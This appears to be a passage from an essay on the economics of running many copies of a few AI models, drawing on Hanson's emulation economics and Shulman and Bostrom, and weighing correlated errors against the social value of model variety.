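Instances far outnumber models on any of these counts. The estimated world traffic of 5 billion tokens per second in early 2026 would occupy about 16 million instances, if a ninth of the tokens were output and each instance generated 35 output tokens per second. If those instances were divided equally among the 95 notable models of 2025, each model would have about 170,000.

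The hardware estimate for late 2027 was 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents using frontier models. Dividing 33 million agents among 306 models gives more than 100,000 per model, and dividing 171 million among 15 leading models gives about 11 million. The true ratio may be higher than the first figure, because developers will have retired many of the 306 models by then and customers will use the rest very unequally.

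### Many copies of a few people

Economists and philosophers expected something like this before anyone served language models at scale. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a future in which people scan human brains and run them as software. He expects most of these emulations, which he calls "ems", to descend from a few hundred people.

Hanson explained to Gizmodo what would determine an em's wage. Written as a formula, it is

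wage = hardware + (training cost / number of trained copies) + extra payoff

The extra payoff is the amount needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same type of job. The rest has the same form as F/Q + c, but with copies instead of tokens.

Cheap copying also makes small differences in ability decisive. The best human surgeon can perform only a few operations a day, so hospitals need thousands of other surgeons. If hospitals could copy the best one, they would have little reason to hire the rest. Suppose each copy of the best worker produces $100,000 of work a year, each copy of the second best produces $99,000, and both cost the same to run. An employer with 10,000 copies would lose $10 million a year by choosing the second best.

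In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) focus more on the number of digital minds than on the number of kinds. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly, so digital minds could multiply for as long as their work pays for new hardware. Competition could then push wages down to the cost of running a digital mind, which may be too little for humans to live on. Owners could also delete a mind at any time and replace it with a copy of the newest edition. If they did so whenever a new edition earned more on the same hardware, few kinds would exist at any one time.

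Today's serving costs support much of this. Developers spread one training cost over millions of copies and retire old models to make room for new ones. Copying is even cheaper than in Hanson's scenario because the instances on a replica share one set of weights, whereas each em has its own brain to store and run.

That last saving is a weaker reason to expect few models than it seems, because it requires only enough identical copies to fill a batch, and the traffic of early 2026 could have filled batches for hundreds of different models. Once a model has enough traffic to fill its batches, the cost of training is the main limit on variety. A developer can also train a new model whenever a group of customers is large enough to pay for it, whereas employers in Hanson's scenario can choose only among people who already exist.

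Prices for the best models are still above the cost of running them, as Anthropic's margin shows. Prices are much closer to cost for older abilities that many developers can offer. Shulman and Bostrom's moral argument requires that some of these systems be minds, and serving costs have no bearing on whether they are.

### When variety is worth paying for

Identical systems tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three AI systems look for problems in a contract and the majority decides. If each misses 10% of the problems and their errors are independent, the majority misses 2.8%. If all three are instead instances of one model that always misses the same 8% of the problems and misses another 2% by chance, the majority misses 8.1%. Even a thousand instances would still miss 8%.

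Using different models doesn't make errors fully independent. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on the answers of a competitor's model. Two models with different names may therefore make many of the same mistakes, and a count of models overstates their variety.

When several developers already sell models, a customer can have a second model read the same contract as the first for about 10 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, without paying for another training run. The second reading is worth buying if a missed clause could cost thousands of dollars. A developer with only one model would have to train another or buy access to a rival's to offer the same service.

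The case for society as a whole is different, because a flaw in a widely used model can affect everyone at once. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would do L dollars of harm if everyone depended on it. With two equally popular models, a failure is twice as likely, but each one affects half as many people. If the harm is proportional to the number affected, the expected loss doesn't change.

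Variety does help when widespread failures are disproportionately harmful, for instance when hospitals and banks would have no working alternative. If the harm grows with the square of the share affected, each failure of one of the two models causes a loss of L/4, and the expected loss falls from 1% of L to about 0.5%. A second model that costs $5 billion a year is then worth having if L is more than $1 trillion. Customers who choose the cheapest or best model have little reason to consider this benefit, because most of the harm would fall on others. The market may therefore support fewer models than is best for society.

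### Same weights, different histories

Counting sets of weights can also understate how much instances differ, because an instance's behavior depends on its context as well as its weights. One agent may have spent a year on a hospital's software and another a year on a law firm's cases, each keeping notes. Neither could take over the other's work without the other's notes, even if both run on the same replica. That difference may matter more to their employers than the difference between two leading models.

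Notes also make instances differ much more cheaply than private weights do, so the costs favour running many instances, each with its own history, on a few sets of weights.

But separate histories don't protect against shared errors. If a model overlooks a certain kind of clause, a year of notes will help only if someone notices the mistake and it gets recorded. A misleading instruction that works on one instance will probably work on many others.

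Whether such instances are different individuals is a separate question. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or the same person running twice. Two copies seem easier to regard as distinct after a year of separate work than at the moment of copying, but nobody has established how much separate history is enough.
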